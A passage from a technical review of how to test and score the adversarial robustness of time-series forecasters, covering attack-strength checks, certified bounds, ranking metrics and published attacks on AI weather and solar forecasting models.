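∇L(δ) = (2/H) · Σₕ (f(x + δ)ₕ − f(x)ₕ) · ∇f(x + δ)ₕ

At δ = 0, every bracket in the second line is zero, so the gradient is also zero. An attack that starts from the unaltered window never changes it, however many steps it takes, so the model looks perfectly robust. FGSM always fails because it takes its only step from the unaltered window. Using absolute error instead does not help, because its slope is undefined at zero and the PyTorch software library sets it to zero.

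A small random starting perturbation is enough to avoid the zero gradient, because the sign function discards the gradient's size. Zhang and colleagues use the clean forecast as the reference, and their description of PGD gives no starting point. Their attack damaged all four models, so it cannot have stayed at zero, but anyone repeating the test from the printed formulas could easily start at zero and never move. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem in their indirect attack on related series. They start from zero but aim for a distant target, such as 100 times the original forecast, so the gradient is not zero at the start.

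One random start may not be enough. Consider a two-hour forecast based on two readings. The first hour's forecast moves by the change in the first reading plus half the change in the second, and the second hour's forecast moves by the change in the second reading. With a budget of 0.1 kW:

| Change to the two readings (kW) | Shift in the two forecasts (kW) | Mean squared shift |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1, +0.1 | +0.15, +0.10 | 0.0163 |
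| +0.1, −0.1 | +0.05, −0.10 | 0.0063 |

PGD can get stuck at the second row because any small step away from it reduces the shift. If PGD takes small steps from a uniformly random start, it ends there, or at the mirror image with both signs reversed, about 28% of the time. With three independent starts, the chance that all of them end at one of these two points is about 2%. This forecaster is linear, so the problem does not require a complicated network.

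Moving a forecast away from its clean value can bring it closer to the truth. For example, UniTS's error on US Births fell by 1% under the SimBA attack. A tester who has the true outcomes can run one attack towards a high target and one towards a low target, and keep whichever gives the larger error.

### When a black-box attack beats PGD

An attacker who has the model's parameters can also query it, so a white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can. If a query-only attack does more damage than PGD within the same budget, then PGD did not find the most damaging perturbation. The table shows the relative degradation that Zhang and colleagues measured for two models.

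| Dataset | TimeMoE, PGD | TimeMoE, SimBA | UniTS, PGD | UniTS, SimBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop Seattle | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| BizITObs-L2C | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Electricity | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| ETT1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| Hierarchical Sales | 0.08 | 0.71 | 1.46 | 0.23 |
| Jena Weather | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Solar | 0.65 | 1.43 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| US Births | 0.81 | 1.60 | 0.06 | −0.01 |

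For UniTS, PGD is the stronger attack on every dataset, as expected. For TimeMoE, it is the weaker one on every dataset, so TimeMoE's low error under PGD is not evidence of robustness. Using the higher error from the two attacks changes some comparisons between models. On ETT1, TimeMoE's error under attack rises from about 0.26, the lowest of the four models, to 0.40, above UniTS's 0.32.

Expert routing may have disrupted the gradient, but there are two other possible explanations for SimBA's unusual success against TimeMoE. First, SimBA's printed update rule does not clip the change to the budget, so SimBA may have made larger changes than PGD could. That should have helped it against the other models too, but it never beat PGD on TimesFM or UniTS, and beat it only once on Moirai, by 0.39 to 0.35. Second, PGD used a fixed step of 0.05 while the budget varied with the variance of the window,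 so the step may have been far too large or too small on some datasets. But that would affect all four models on a dataset. Routing remains the most likely cause, but nobody has tested this. One test would be to average TimeMoE's gradient over small random changes to the input.

A weak result from a black-box attack is little evidence that the model is robust. The team also tried zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO), which estimates the gradient by changing one reading at a time, and it was the weakest of their attacks. Estimating the full gradient for 128 readings takes at least 129 queries, so ZOO's limit of 500 queries allowed only three complete updates.

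### When ten steps do less than one

Ten steps of PGD should do at least as much damage as one step of FGSM, but in the experiments by Su and colleagues they did less. The table gives the percentage rise in MSE under FGSM, ten steps of the basic iterative method (BIM), and ten steps of PGD. BIM starts from the original window, and PGD from a random point. The consistency rule, which allows only one altered value per reading, applies in every row except the last.

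| Test | FGSM | BIM | PGD | PGD ÷ BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETT, average of four models | 6.1 | 6.3 | 4.6 | 0.73 |
| Electricity, average of four models | 8.0 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.72 |
| Traffic, TimesNet, with the consistency rule | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 0.74 |
| Traffic, TimesNet, without the rule | 85.9 | 85.9 | 59.6 | 0.69 |

The step size explains the gap. Each of the ten steps was a tenth of the budget ε, so an attack could move a reading by at most ε. That is just enough to reach the limit from the original value, but PGD starts at a random offset between −ε and +ε. If the best change is +ε, a reading that starts above zero can reach it, but one that starts at −0.6ε only gets to +0.4ε. On average, readings end at +0.75ε.

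For a roughly linear forecaster, a shift three quarters as large gives between 56% and 75% of the rise in MSE, depending on how much of the rise comes from the squared term in the formula for adversarial MSE. All four ratios are in this range. FGSM and BIM also give identical results on Traffic, as they would if the gradient kept the same signs and BIM moved in a straight line to the point that FGSM reaches in one step.

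The consistency rule is not the main cause. It weakened all three attacks enormously, but PGD trails by about the same proportion without it.

The number of steps multiplied by the step size must be at least 2ε for the attack to be able to reach any allowed value from any start. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) used a safer total of 5ε for image classifiers, in 20 steps of 0.25ε. It ran the attack from three random starts and kept the worst result for each image. The loss levelled off before the twentieth step.

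The formula of Su and colleagues sets the step size to ε divided by the number of steps. With that formula, adding steps would not have revealed the problem, because the total distance would have stayed at ε.

Their results contain another sign that the attack was too weak. On ETT, their strongest attack, MI-TGAM, raised iTransformer's MSE by 8.1% when it used iTransformer's own gradients. Changes computed on SegRNN and then applied to iTransformer raised it by 10.6%, and changes computed on FreTS raised it by 9.9%. An attack that uses the target model's own gradients should do at least as well as one transferred from another model, so 8.1% understates how much an attack can raise the error. Using 10.6% instead would not change the order of the four models on that dataset.

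### When two attacks face different limits

Anand and Pappas compared PGD with their model-free attack, which rescales the whole input window and did more damage on all three of these datasets:

| Dataset | Clean MAE | MAE under PGD | MAE under model-free attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Traffic | 0.0121 | 0.0692 | 0.2607 |
| River Flow | 10.62 | 8.89 | 12.43 |
| US Births | 379.1 | 379.5 | 922.4 |

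Before concluding that PGD is weak, a tester should check whether both attacks stayed within the same limits. Both had the same alarm threshold on the forecast error. PGD checks the threshold after every step and discards any step that would cross it, whereas the model-free attack calculates its scaling factor in advance and can overshoot if the assumptions it relies on about the forecaster are slightly wrong. Neither attack had a limit on the size of the input change, so the model-free attack may also have altered the readings much more than PGD did.

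Even so, PGD was clearly underpowered, and not only on US Births. On River Flow, the error under attack is lower than the clean error. An attack can always leave the window unchanged, so a working one should never lower the error. Either the two figures come from different windows or PGD moved the forecasts closer to the true values. On San Francisco Traffic, PGD gave the same error, 0.0692, under a second detector that checks the input instead of the forecast. This suggests that neither detector stopped the attack and that PGD ran out of steps.

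The paper's comparison uses PGD "with a small step size". In a fairer test, the tester would increase the step size until the detector stops PGD, count the alarms for both attacks, and report how much each one changed the input.

The weakness of PGD also affects the adversarial training results described earlier, because Anand and Pappas used PGD for both training and testing. Carlini and colleagues warn against using the same attack for both, because a model can learn to resist that attack in particular. The model-free results cover only the forecasters before adversarial training.

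### Eight checks

"Obfuscated Gradients" lists five warning signs of masked gradients, including one-step attacks that beat iterative ones and black-box attacks that beat white-box ones. Carlini and colleagues turned such signs into a longer checklist for classifiers. The table adapts that checklist to forecasting.

| Check | What to do | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Try many random changes within the budget on each window | A random change does more damage than the attack |
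| More steps | Double the number of steps and keep their size | The error is still rising |
| Restarts | Start from several random points and keep the worst result for each window | Each new start raises the error noticeably |
| Step size | Try, for example, ε/10, ε/4 and ε, with a total distance of at least 2ε | One size does much more damage than the one in use |
| Second loss | Use absolute error, or targets far above and below the forecast | The new loss leads to a larger error on the measure being reported |
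| Black-box attack | Run SimBA or estimate gradients, with enough queries | It beats the white-box attack on more than a few windows |
| Transfer | Compute the changes on a similar model, ideally one without binning or routing | The borrowed changes do more damage than the direct attack |
| Very large budget | Raise ε until the attacker can replace the whole window | The error stops rising too early, or falls |

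Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random changes per example for the first check. The last check needs a reference error, because forecasting has no equivalent of 0% accuracy. To get one, a tester can run the model on all the other windows in the test set and record the largest error against the original window's outcome. Once the budget is large enough to turn the original window into any of the others, a good attack must cause an error at least that large.

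A tester should compare attacks window by window, because an average can hide windows where an attack failed. If one attack gives squared errors of 1 and 4 on two windows and another gives 3 and 2, both average 2.5. Keeping the larger error for each window gives an average of 3.5, which is a better estimate of the adversarial error.

The attacks should also differ in kind. BIM and PGD are nearly the same method, so running both adds little. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines several complementary attacks that need no tuning. According to Durgule, many models that had seemed reliable did much worse against it. AutoAttack was designed for classifiers, so a tester would have to replace its losses before using it on a forecaster.

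Tramèr and colleagues doubt that any fixed set of attacks is enough. No single strategy worked on all thirteen defences they studied, and they conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". One common mistake was using a loss that did not match the attacker's goal, so even a perfect search could fail. In forecasting, this happens if the attacker wants a low forecast but the attack maximises squared error. For the five-reading forecaster, the attack would find the change that raises the forecast by 0.14 kW, and the tester might conclude that nobody can lower the forecast.

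A tester can check the attack code by running it on a linear one-step forecaster, whose exact worst-case error, |e| + ε‖w‖₁, is known. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying a new attack on models built to be broken, and this forecaster is ideal for that. An attack with the settings that Su and colleagues used for PGD would increase the error by only about three quarters of ε‖w‖₁, so the tester would know that something was wrong.

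### Bounds from above

A certified bound is a proven upper limit on how far any allowed change to a given window can move the forecast, so it holds against any attacker, and gradient masking cannot distort it. For a linear forecaster, the exact formula is already such a bound. For neural networks, exact proofs often take too much computation even for networks of modest size, as Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019.

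Randomised smoothing changes the forecaster so that computing a bound takes less computation. It adds random noise to the window many times, runs the model on each noisy copy, and combines the forecasts. Yoon and colleagues extended the method, with a certificate, from classification to forecasts of single series, and Liu and colleagues later did the same for forecasts of several related series.

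A version that uses the median is easy to derive. Let the noise on each reading be normal with a standard deviation of σ, and let F(x) be the median forecast over all noisy copies of x. If an attacker makes any change δ with an ℓ2 size of at most ε, then

q₋ ≤ F(x + δ) ≤ q₊

Here q₋ and q₊ are percentiles of the noisy forecasts for the unaltered window, at levels Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

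The upper limit holds because moving the centre of normal noise by ε can reduce the probability of an event from Φ(ε/σ) to no lower than Φ(0), which is one half. On the unaltered window, a noisy forecast is at most q₊ with probability Φ(ε/σ). On the altered window, at least half of the noisy forecasts are therefore still at most q₊, and so is their median. The lower limit follows in the same way.

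For the five-reading forecaster with σ = 0.5 kW and an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 kW, the levels are 42% and 58%. The noisy forecasts have a mean of 2.25 kW and a standard deviation of 0.43 kW, so those percentiles are about 2.16 and 2.34 kW. No allowed change can move the smoothed forecast by more than 0.086 kW. If the true value is 2.15 kW, the error cannot exceed 0.19 kW. The bound equals the true worst case for this linear forecaster, but it may be much looser for a neural network.

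The guarantee has several limits:

- It applies to the smoothed forecaster, not the original one. More noise brings the two levels closer together, but it also blurs the recent readings that make the forecast accurate.
- It weakens quickly when the budget applies to each reading. A change of 0.1 kW to each of 168 readings has an ℓ2 size of 1.3 kW. With σ = 0.5 kW, the levels become 0.5% and 99.5%, so the bound covers nearly the whole range of noisy forecasts.
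- The tester has to estimate the percentiles from a sample. With 1,000 noisy copies, the 58% level corresponds to about the 579th-lowest forecast, but being 99% sure of not underestimating it means using about the 617th.
- It covers only the windows that the tester checked. Carlini and colleagues point out that such proofs say nothing about new inputs, which are what a user cares about.

The true worst case lies between the largest shift an attack finds and the limit a certificate proves. If the attacker can change each of the five readings by 0.1 kW, the certificate limits the shift to 0.19 kW, and a good attack finds the true maximum of 0.14 kW. An attack that moves the readings only three quarters of the allowed distance finds 0.105 kW. The wider gap would be a reason to run the eight checks again, though it would not prove that the attack was weak, because the certificate could be loose.

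## How should robustness be scored and models ranked?

Testers should rank models by their adversarial error at a stated budget and report the clean error beside it. Relative degradation makes accurate models look fragile, and the best-known evidence for a trade-off between accuracy and robustness depends on that measure.

### Six scores

Write C for a model's clean error and A for its adversarial error.

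| Score | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial error | A | How wrong are the forecasts under attack? |
| Absolute increase | A − C | How much error does the attack add? |
| Relative degradation | (A − C) / C | By what proportion does the error grow? |
| Relative error deviation (RED) | (A − C) / (C + c), or (C − A) / (C + c) for a targeted attack | How far did the attack get, relative to the starting error? |
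| Success rate | Share of windows with error at most ξ before the attack and above γ after it | How often does an acceptable forecast become unacceptable? |
| Error curve | A plotted against ε | At which budget does one model overtake another? |

In RED, c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For a targeted attack, both errors are distances from the attacker's target.

These scores can disagree completely. At a budget of 0.5, the three simple forecasters described earlier score as follows:

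| Forecaster | Clean MAE | Adversarial MAE | Absolute increase | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear extrapolation | 0.6 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 250% |
| Repeat the last value | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Constant | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0% |

The constant forecast gets a perfect zero for error increase and relative degradation at every attack budget, but its error under attack is twice that of a forecast that repeats the last value.

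Zhang and colleagues introduced RED because their models had different clean errors and they wanted one measure for targeted and untargeted attacks. They warn that RED can overstate an attack's effect when the clean error is very low, and they also plot error against ε. They found that short-term forecasts usually had a higher RED than long-term ones. One explanation they offer is that long-term forecasts are less accurate before the attack, so their relative increase in error is smaller.

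Their targeted results show how much RED depends on its denominator, the forecast's starting distance from the target. In one test, the target was the model's own forecast with an offset added to part of the horizon. When PGD pushed UniTS towards this target, RED was −6.2 for an offset over the last quarter of the horizon and −2.6 for one over the last half, so the forecast ended up 7.2 and 3.6 times as far from the target as it began. If the offset per step was the same, the starting distance was twice as large when the offset covered half the horizon. The forecast would then have finished almost equally far from the target in both cases, and nearly all of the difference in RED would come from the denominator.

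**Success rate.** The two thresholds come from Su and colleagues, who count a change as adversarial only if the forecast was acceptable before it and unacceptable after it. Their results tables, however, give percentage increases in error. A success rate has its own bias toward inaccurate models, which have few acceptable forecasts to lose. Suppose one model is within tolerance on 95 of 100 windows without an attack and 70 under attack, while another drops from 40 to 36. The attack spoils 25 forecasts of the first model and 4 of the second, yet the first is still within tolerance almost twice as often. Scoring models by the share of windows within tolerance under attack avoids this problem.

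**Error curve.** For a linear one-step forecaster, MAE plotted against the attack budget ε is a straight line with slope ‖w‖₁. Two models' lines cross where ε equals the difference in their clean MAEs divided by the difference in their slopes. The curve also shows the largest budget at which a model's MAE stays within a given tolerance. For a tolerance of 1.8, that budget is 0.4 for extrapolation and 0.8 for repeating the last value.

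### Why ratios make accurate models look fragile

For a linear one-step forecaster, the attack adds ε‖w‖₁ to the MAE, so

relative degradation = ε‖w‖₁ / clean MAE

Halving the clean error doubles this score even if the model responds to its input exactly as before. The table compares two invented forecasters whose forecasts an attacker can shift by 0.1 kW. On clean data, one is always off by 0.2 kW and the other by 0.5 kW.

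| | Accurate forecaster | Inaccurate forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Clean MAE (kW) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Adversarial MAE (kW) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Increase in MAE (kW) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Relative degradation, MAE | 50% | 20% |
| Increase in MSE (kW²) | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Relative degradation, MSE | 125% | 44% |

The accurate forecaster has the lower error with and without the attack, but its relative degradation is more than twice as high. The absolute increase in MSE is biased the other way and makes the inaccurate forecaster look more fragile, because adding 0.1 kW to a large error raises the squared error more than adding it to a small one.

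To compare sensitivity alone, a tester can measure how far the attack moves the forecast, |f(x + δ) − f(x)|. This measure does not use the true outcome, so clean error cannot distort it.

### Recalculating the TS-Fault correlation

In TS-Fault, Zhao and colleagues base their correlation of −0.544 between clean accuracy and robustness on median relative degradation. If the 21 models are ranked by their mean MSE under faults instead, the squared differences between the clean and faulted ranks add up to 1,460:

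ρ = 1 − 6 · 1,460 / (21 · 440) ≈ 0.05

The next table gives the correlation for five ways of ranking the same models.

| Ranking by | ρ with clean ranking |
|---|---|
| Median relative degradation | −0.54 |
| Ratio of faulted to clean MSE, averaged over datasets | −0.48 |
| Overall faulted MSE divided by overall clean MSE | −0.41 |
| Absolute increase in MSE | 0.04 |
| Faulted MSE | 0.05 |

The three scores that divide by clean error all show a clearly negative correlation, while the other two show almost none. The results are therefore consistent with the claim that clean error fails to predict performance under these faults, but they don't support the claim that accurate models do worse. With 21 models, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.05 runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible.

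Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the two rankings differ, but argue that both support the same conclusion. They also say that choosing by clean error can be worse than choosing at random, which is true only if the models with the lowest clean error do worse than average under faults. The five most accurate models have an average faulted MSE of 86, compared with 79 for all 21, but the most accurate one, N-BEATS, has 22.

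Some ranks are hard to defend. Repeating the last value ranks fourth for robustness and N-BEATS ranks seventh, although N-BEATS's error is about a third as large on clean data and a sixth as large on faulted data.

The published p-value of 0.011 is inconclusive because it comes from a test of whether the correlation is zero. When a score divides by clean error, some negative correlation is likely even if clean and faulted errors are unrelated. A fairer test would shuffle the clean errors among the models many times, recalculate the ratios each time, and count how often the correlation is at least as negative as the observed one.

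Zhao and colleagues seem to have calculated their correlations for each kind of fault from faulted error rather than relative degradation. The table compares those correlations with ones calculated from the relative degradations the paper lists.

| Kind of fault | Published ρ | ρ by relative degradation |
|---|---|---|
| Time-warped shock | 0.925 | −0.65 |
| Regime-transition missingness | 0.032 | −0.32 |
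| Cascading failure | 0.055 | −0.30 |

Dependency fracture, the fourth kind, has too many ties because most of its degradations round to 0% or 1%. For time-warped shocks, relative degradation cannot produce a value near 0.925. Estimating each model's faulted error from its clean error and degradation gives about 0.98, which is much closer.

Part of the −0.65 for shocks reflects real sensitivity, because the estimated absolute increase also tends to be larger for the accurate models. But no model's median rise exceeds 18%, so choosing a model by relative degradation instead of clean error would mislead a user.

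### Averaging over faults and datasets

Zhao and colleagues prefer the median because, they say, a few extreme settings dominate the mean. But the error grew at least tenfold in 884 of their benchmark's 2,500 combinations of model and setting, so extreme results are not rare there.

Each model faces up to 120 settings, half with faults that barely matter and half with faults that usually multiply the error. If the median rise in error covers all of them, it falls between the two groups and describes neither. That would explain why TCN, a convolutional network, ranks as more robust than the LSTM, even though its median rise under regime-transition faults is 900% and the LSTM's is 9%. Reporting each kind of fault separately avoids the problem.

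When datasets have different scales, averaging raw errors gives more weight to those with large errors. Zhao and colleagues therefore average each model's ratios, but one dataset still dominates. TimesFM's ratio is 2,090 on Electricity and between 148 and 334 on the other five datasets, so Electricity accounts for 63% of its average.

They attribute the extreme ratios on Electricity to its 321 closely correlated series, but low clean error seems to explain more. TimesFM's faulted MSE is similar on Electricity (214) and ETTh1 (234), which has only seven series. But its clean MSE is about 0.10 on Electricity and 0.70 on ETTh1, so its ratio is much higher on Electricity. A forecast that repeats the last value has a high clean MSE on Electricity, about 2.0, and its ratio is lower there (85) than on ETTh1 (154).

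A better way to put datasets on one scale is to divide every model's error on a dataset by the same number, such as the clean error of a seasonal repetition rule on that dataset. This does not change the order of the models within each dataset.

Averages can also hide differences between datasets. N-BEATS has the lowest clean error on average, but on Electricity it ranks 17th of 20. The correlation between clean and faulted MSE is about −0.4 on Electricity and between −0.1 and 0.3 on each of the other datasets. With 20 models, none of these correlations is significant at the 5% level, but the one on Electricity is the strongest sign that models with lower clean error tend to have higher faulted error.

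A tester who uses ratios of attacked to clean error should average the errors across windows before dividing, because a single window that the model happened to forecast almost perfectly can dominate an average of ratios. Suppose a model misses by 0.1 kW on one window and 1.0 kW on another, and an attack adds 0.2 kW to both misses. The squared errors grow by factors of 9 and 1.44, which average 5.2. Dividing the average attacked squared error by the average clean squared error gives 1.5.

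Ranking models by worst-case error can lead to the opposite conclusion from ranking them by average error. In the sensor-fault benchmark of Windmann and colleagues, adding RevIN raised the worst-fault error on ETTh1 and Traffic but lowered the average error over all eight faults. An operator who expects a mixture of faults might want RevIN, while one who has to plan for the worst fault would not.

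Evaluators should also report which fault produced each worst-case score, since two models may have different worst faults. When Windmann and colleagues redrew the test windows and the random faults, the worst fault changed for three of seven models on the Beijing data, but the broader type of fault changed for only one.

### How certain is a ranking?

Retraining a model with a different random seed can change its rank a great deal. Windmann and colleagues trained TSMixer with three seeds on the Penmanshiel wind-turbine data. Its worst-scenario degradation was 1.26, 1.13 and 1.47, which placed it fifth, second and last of seven. But in 18 of 20 combinations of retrained model and dataset, degradation varied by no more than 0.12 across seeds, and the best model by each measure never changed.

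The rank correlations between clean and worst-scenario error were also fairly stable, with ρ ranging from 0.04 to 0.21 on the Beijing data and from 0.63 to 0.71 on the Penmanshiel data. A tester can therefore know the overall correlation reasonably well and still be unsure of a particular model's rank.

Because test windows overlap, a test set usually contains less information than the same number of independent windows would. In this benchmark, Windmann and colleagues draw 10,000 windows with replacement from each test set. The ETTh1 test period has only about 3,480 hourly readings, and a window with its horizon spans 192 of them, so only 18 fit without overlapping. A confidence interval that treated the 10,000 windows as independent would be far too narrow.

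A block bootstrap takes the overlap into account:

1. Cut the test period into blocks at least as long as one window plus its horizon.
2. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, until they match the original test set in length.
3. Calculate every model's clean and adversarial error on the same blocks, then both rankings and ρ.
4. Repeat this about 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

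The interval will be rough with only 18 blocks, and it does not include the effect of retraining, so a tester should also report the variation between seeds.

On a single dataset, four models have a one-in-24 chance of keeping their order by coincidence. In the white-box tests by Su and colleagues, the order held on two of three datasets. If the datasets were independent, chance would produce at least two such matches about once in 200 times, so coincidence is an unlikely explanation.

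A rank correlation also gives equal weight to every position, although a user picks only one model. The adversarial error of the model with the lowest clean error, divided by the lowest adversarial error of any model, is easier to interpret. This ratio measures how much larger the error under attack is when a user chooses by clean error. On Su and colleagues' Electricity data, it is 0.240 / 0.225, or 1.07. In TS-Fault, with faulted error in place of adversarial error, it is 21.6 / 0.775, or about 28.

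### A reporting template

A complete report fits on a page:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker's goal, knowledge and access, and whether the test covers retraining |
| Allowed changes | Limits in physical units and in standard deviations, and which readings the attacker can change |
| Attack | Methods, steps, step sizes and restarts, with the results of the strength checks |
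| Models | Training data, tuning effort and number of seeds |
| Controls | A constant forecast, the last value repeated, and the previous day or week repeated |
| Main results | Clean and adversarial error for every model and control, by dataset, at three or more budgets |
| Supporting results | Absolute increase, relative degradation, and share of windows within tolerance before and after the attack |
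| Averages | The method of averaging and the common denominator for each dataset |
| Uncertainty | Range over seeds and block-bootstrap intervals |
| Rankings | Both orders, ρ with the number of models, and the cost of choosing by clean error |
| Decision | The error limit set before the test, and the chosen model |

The controls need no training and make the other numbers easier to judge. For example, a constant forecast at the training mean shows how large the error is when the input is ignored. TS-Fault has no such control. If Zhao and colleagues standardised their series, as the error levels suggest, a constant forecast would have an MSE of around 1 and would beat 19 of the 21 models under faults, since those 19 all have an MSE above 7.

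A forecast that repeats the previous day also tests the attack. In a 24-hour forecast, each hour copies a different reading, so if the attacker can change every reading by ε and knows the outcome, the adversarial MAE should be exactly the clean MAE plus ε. A lower figure means the attack is not working properly.

### Choosing a model when the errors disagree

Windmann and colleagues put the absolute error under the worst fault first when judging the size of errors in deployment, and read it together with clean error and degradation. The following rule applies the same priority to attacks:

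1. Before testing, set the highest adversarial error that the operation can tolerate at the stated budget. It should not exceed the error of the constant forecast.
2. Reject every model whose adversarial error is above that limit, allowing for uncertainty.
3. Choose the remaining model with the lowest clean error.
4. If other remaining models have practically the same clean error, choose the one among them with the lowest adversarial error. The variation between seeds shows what counts as practically the same. In Windmann and colleagues' tests, the clean MSE of a retrained model typically varied by about 0.007.
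5. If no model passes, reduce the attacker's access to the data or use a control that does pass.

When an operator cannot set a limit, a break-even calculation helps. Suppose that model 1 is better on clean data and model 2 is better under attack. If attacks affect a share p of forecasts, the two have the same average error when

p = (C₂ − C₁) / ((C₂ − C₁) + (A₁ − A₂))

On Su and colleagues' Electricity data, attacks raise iTransformer's MSE from 0.154 to 0.240 and FreTS's from 0.195 to 0.225. The two models break even when 73% of forecasts are attacked, so iTransformer is the better choice unless attacks are more common than that. On Zhang and colleagues' Solar data, PGD raises TimesFM's normalised MAE from 0.36 to about 17.9 and UniTS's from 0.42 to 0.56. The break-even share there is 0.3%, or about 30 hours a year, so UniTS would be the better choice even if attacks were rare.

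The calculation assumes that all errors of the same size do equal harm. An attacker may attack only in the few hours when a wrong forecast does the most harm, so an operator should weight those hours more heavily or set a separate limit for them.

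## Do the same problems arise in weather, driving and other regression tasks?

Models that forecast weather, solar power and traffic can also be both accurate on clean data and easy to attack. There is much less evidence on whether these models rank in the same order under attack as they do on clean data. The weather studies attack only one model per dataset, and the most detailed solar and driving studies compare three models.

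### False extremes in a global weather forecast

GenCast, Google's AI weather model, describes the atmosphere as values on a global grid. It predicts the next state from the latest two, then uses that prediction as input for the following step. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) tested whether someone who controls a single weather satellite could steer these forecasts.

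Their attacker knows the model's parameters, which is realistic because most leading AI weather models are public. The attack alters the grid two days before the target time. For each variable, such as temperature, the changes must average zero over the grid, and their standard deviation is limited. The team based the limit on the background error, the usual gap between a short-range forecast and the state estimated once new observations arrive. They allowed noise to increase by up to 0.25% of that error's standard deviation, which they consider smaller than one satellite's influence.

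They picked 100 populated places at random and tried to make GenCast predict extreme wind, heat or rain there.

| Target | Noise needed for a false extreme | Average rise at the full budget | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | about 0.08% | 30.7 m/s | 3.07% |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | 24.6°C | 2.96% |
| Rain over 12 hours | under 0.05% | 221 mm | 0.20% |

The attack could also hide real events. In a replay of Hurricane Katrina, it moved the predicted landfall away from New Orleans.

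The attack Imgrund and colleagues describe can change every value on the grid. They say it changes less than 0.1% of the measurements, but this percentage is a noise level.

The size of the budget is also unclear. Added noise with a standard deviation 0.25% of the background error's would raise the total variance by only 0.0006%. A variance test on the grid's 5 million values could not detect that, because chance alone moves the measured variance by about 0.06%. Yet the team's test detected an older attack in 46% of temperature cases, even though that attack needed less than the full budget on average. The results make more sense if the budget lets the standard deviation of the total noise rise by up to 0.25%, which takes added noise with a standard deviation about 7% of the background error's.

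The low detection rates come from a test that is given the exact normal variance, which no real forecaster would know. But the test measures only total variance, not where the changes are. An attack confined to 1% of the grid could change each value there by ten times the permitted standard deviation, and a check on local patterns might detect that. The failure of this one simple test therefore doesn't show that detection is impossible.

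### One variable or one region

*Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, December 2025) describes an attack on FourCastNet, an AI weather model from Nvidia. The attacker also knows the model's parameters, and alters the starting conditions to try to make the 24-hour forecast look like the weather expected after 120 hours.

With no limit on the changes, the forecast was closer to this target than to the true weather. The team then let the attacker change only the temperature near the ground, one of FourCastNet's 20 variables, and the result was similar. When they restricted the changes to a patch over South America, the forecast there changed but did not match the target. They suspect that the model mixes information between regions, which dilutes a local change. They showed these effects on maps but gave no average error, and they did not test detection.

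The total size of a concentrated attack can understate how much it changes each value. The paper compares the attacks with random noise that FourCastNet tolerates well. By total ℓ2 size, the temperature attack was 57% as large as the noise and the regional attack 11%. But the noise affects all 20 variables everywhere, while the attacks concentrate on a few values. Per altered value, the temperature attack's changes were about 2.5 times as large as the noise, and the regional attack's were twice as large.

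### What is different about weather

Before a forecast, weather services blend observations from satellites, balloons, ships, aircraft and ground stations into one grid. This gives an attacker many places to insert false data, but the other sources dilute it. Both studies altered the grid after blending, so neither shows that false satellite readings could produce the required changes. Services also update their forecasts continually, so an attacker might have to keep the false data consistent for days. An attacker without the model's parameters would have to query it repeatedly, and Imgrund and colleagues estimate that 1,000 queries to a model that runs every 12 hours would take about 500 days.

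**Physical consistency.** Temperature, pressure and wind depend on each other, and neighbouring places usually have similar weather. An attack that changes temperature alone can produce a state that the atmosphere would never reach. In *FABLE*, Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) measured how well several attacks preserve the similarity between neighbouring places and between successive days. Two existing attacks, including one designed for wind power forecasts, distorted both patterns. Their own method separates broad weather patterns from fine detail and puts most of the change into the detail. It preserved the patterns better but left the forecast further from the attacker's target, so a test that doesn't require attacks to preserve these patterns may overstate what a careful attacker can do.

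When a model uses its own forecast as input for the next step, a disturbance can grow with each step. If each step enlarges it by half, four steps make it about five times as large. The repetition also makes gradients hard to compute. GenCast produces each 12-hour step by removing noise from a random starting state in 40 rounds, so a two-day forecast takes 160 rounds. Imgrund and colleagues approximated each step with two rounds. With a simpler approximation, their attack shifted the wind forecast only 59% as far, the temperature forecast 72% as far and the rain forecast 34% as far. Two older attacks never reached the extreme threshold for wind or rain within the budget.

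Some of this sensitivity may be correct. Small differences in the real atmosphere can grow into large ones, and an accurate model has to reproduce that. Neither study ran the altered grids through a physics-based model, which would show how much of the shift comes from the weather and how much from the AI model.

### Solar power from sky images

Some solar forecasters estimate a plant's output from photographs of the sky. In *FEMUS-Nowcast*, Tusher, Rahman and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who alters these images on their way from the camera to the control system. They compared their own model, FEMUS-Nowcast, with an older convolutional network called SUNSET and a simpler neural network (ANN). The table gives each model's RMSE in kilowatts at the largest budget, 0.02.

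| Model | Sunny, clean | Sunny, PGD | Sunny, FGSM | Cloudy, clean | Cloudy, PGD | Cloudy, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMUS-Nowcast | 0.41 | 2.43 | 3.28 | 3.04 | 4.38 | 7.62 |
| ANN | 0.55 | 7.32 | 8.74 | 3.20 | 11.21 | 16.05 |
| SUNSET | 0.80 | 2.62 | 4.00 | 3.32 | 3.91 | 6.66 |

The models' ranking changes under both attacks. On sunny days, the ANN falls from second to third (ρ = 0.5). On cloudy days, SUNSET rises from third to first (ρ = −0.5), but the models' clean errors on those days differ by only 9%. With only three models, either result could easily be due to chance.

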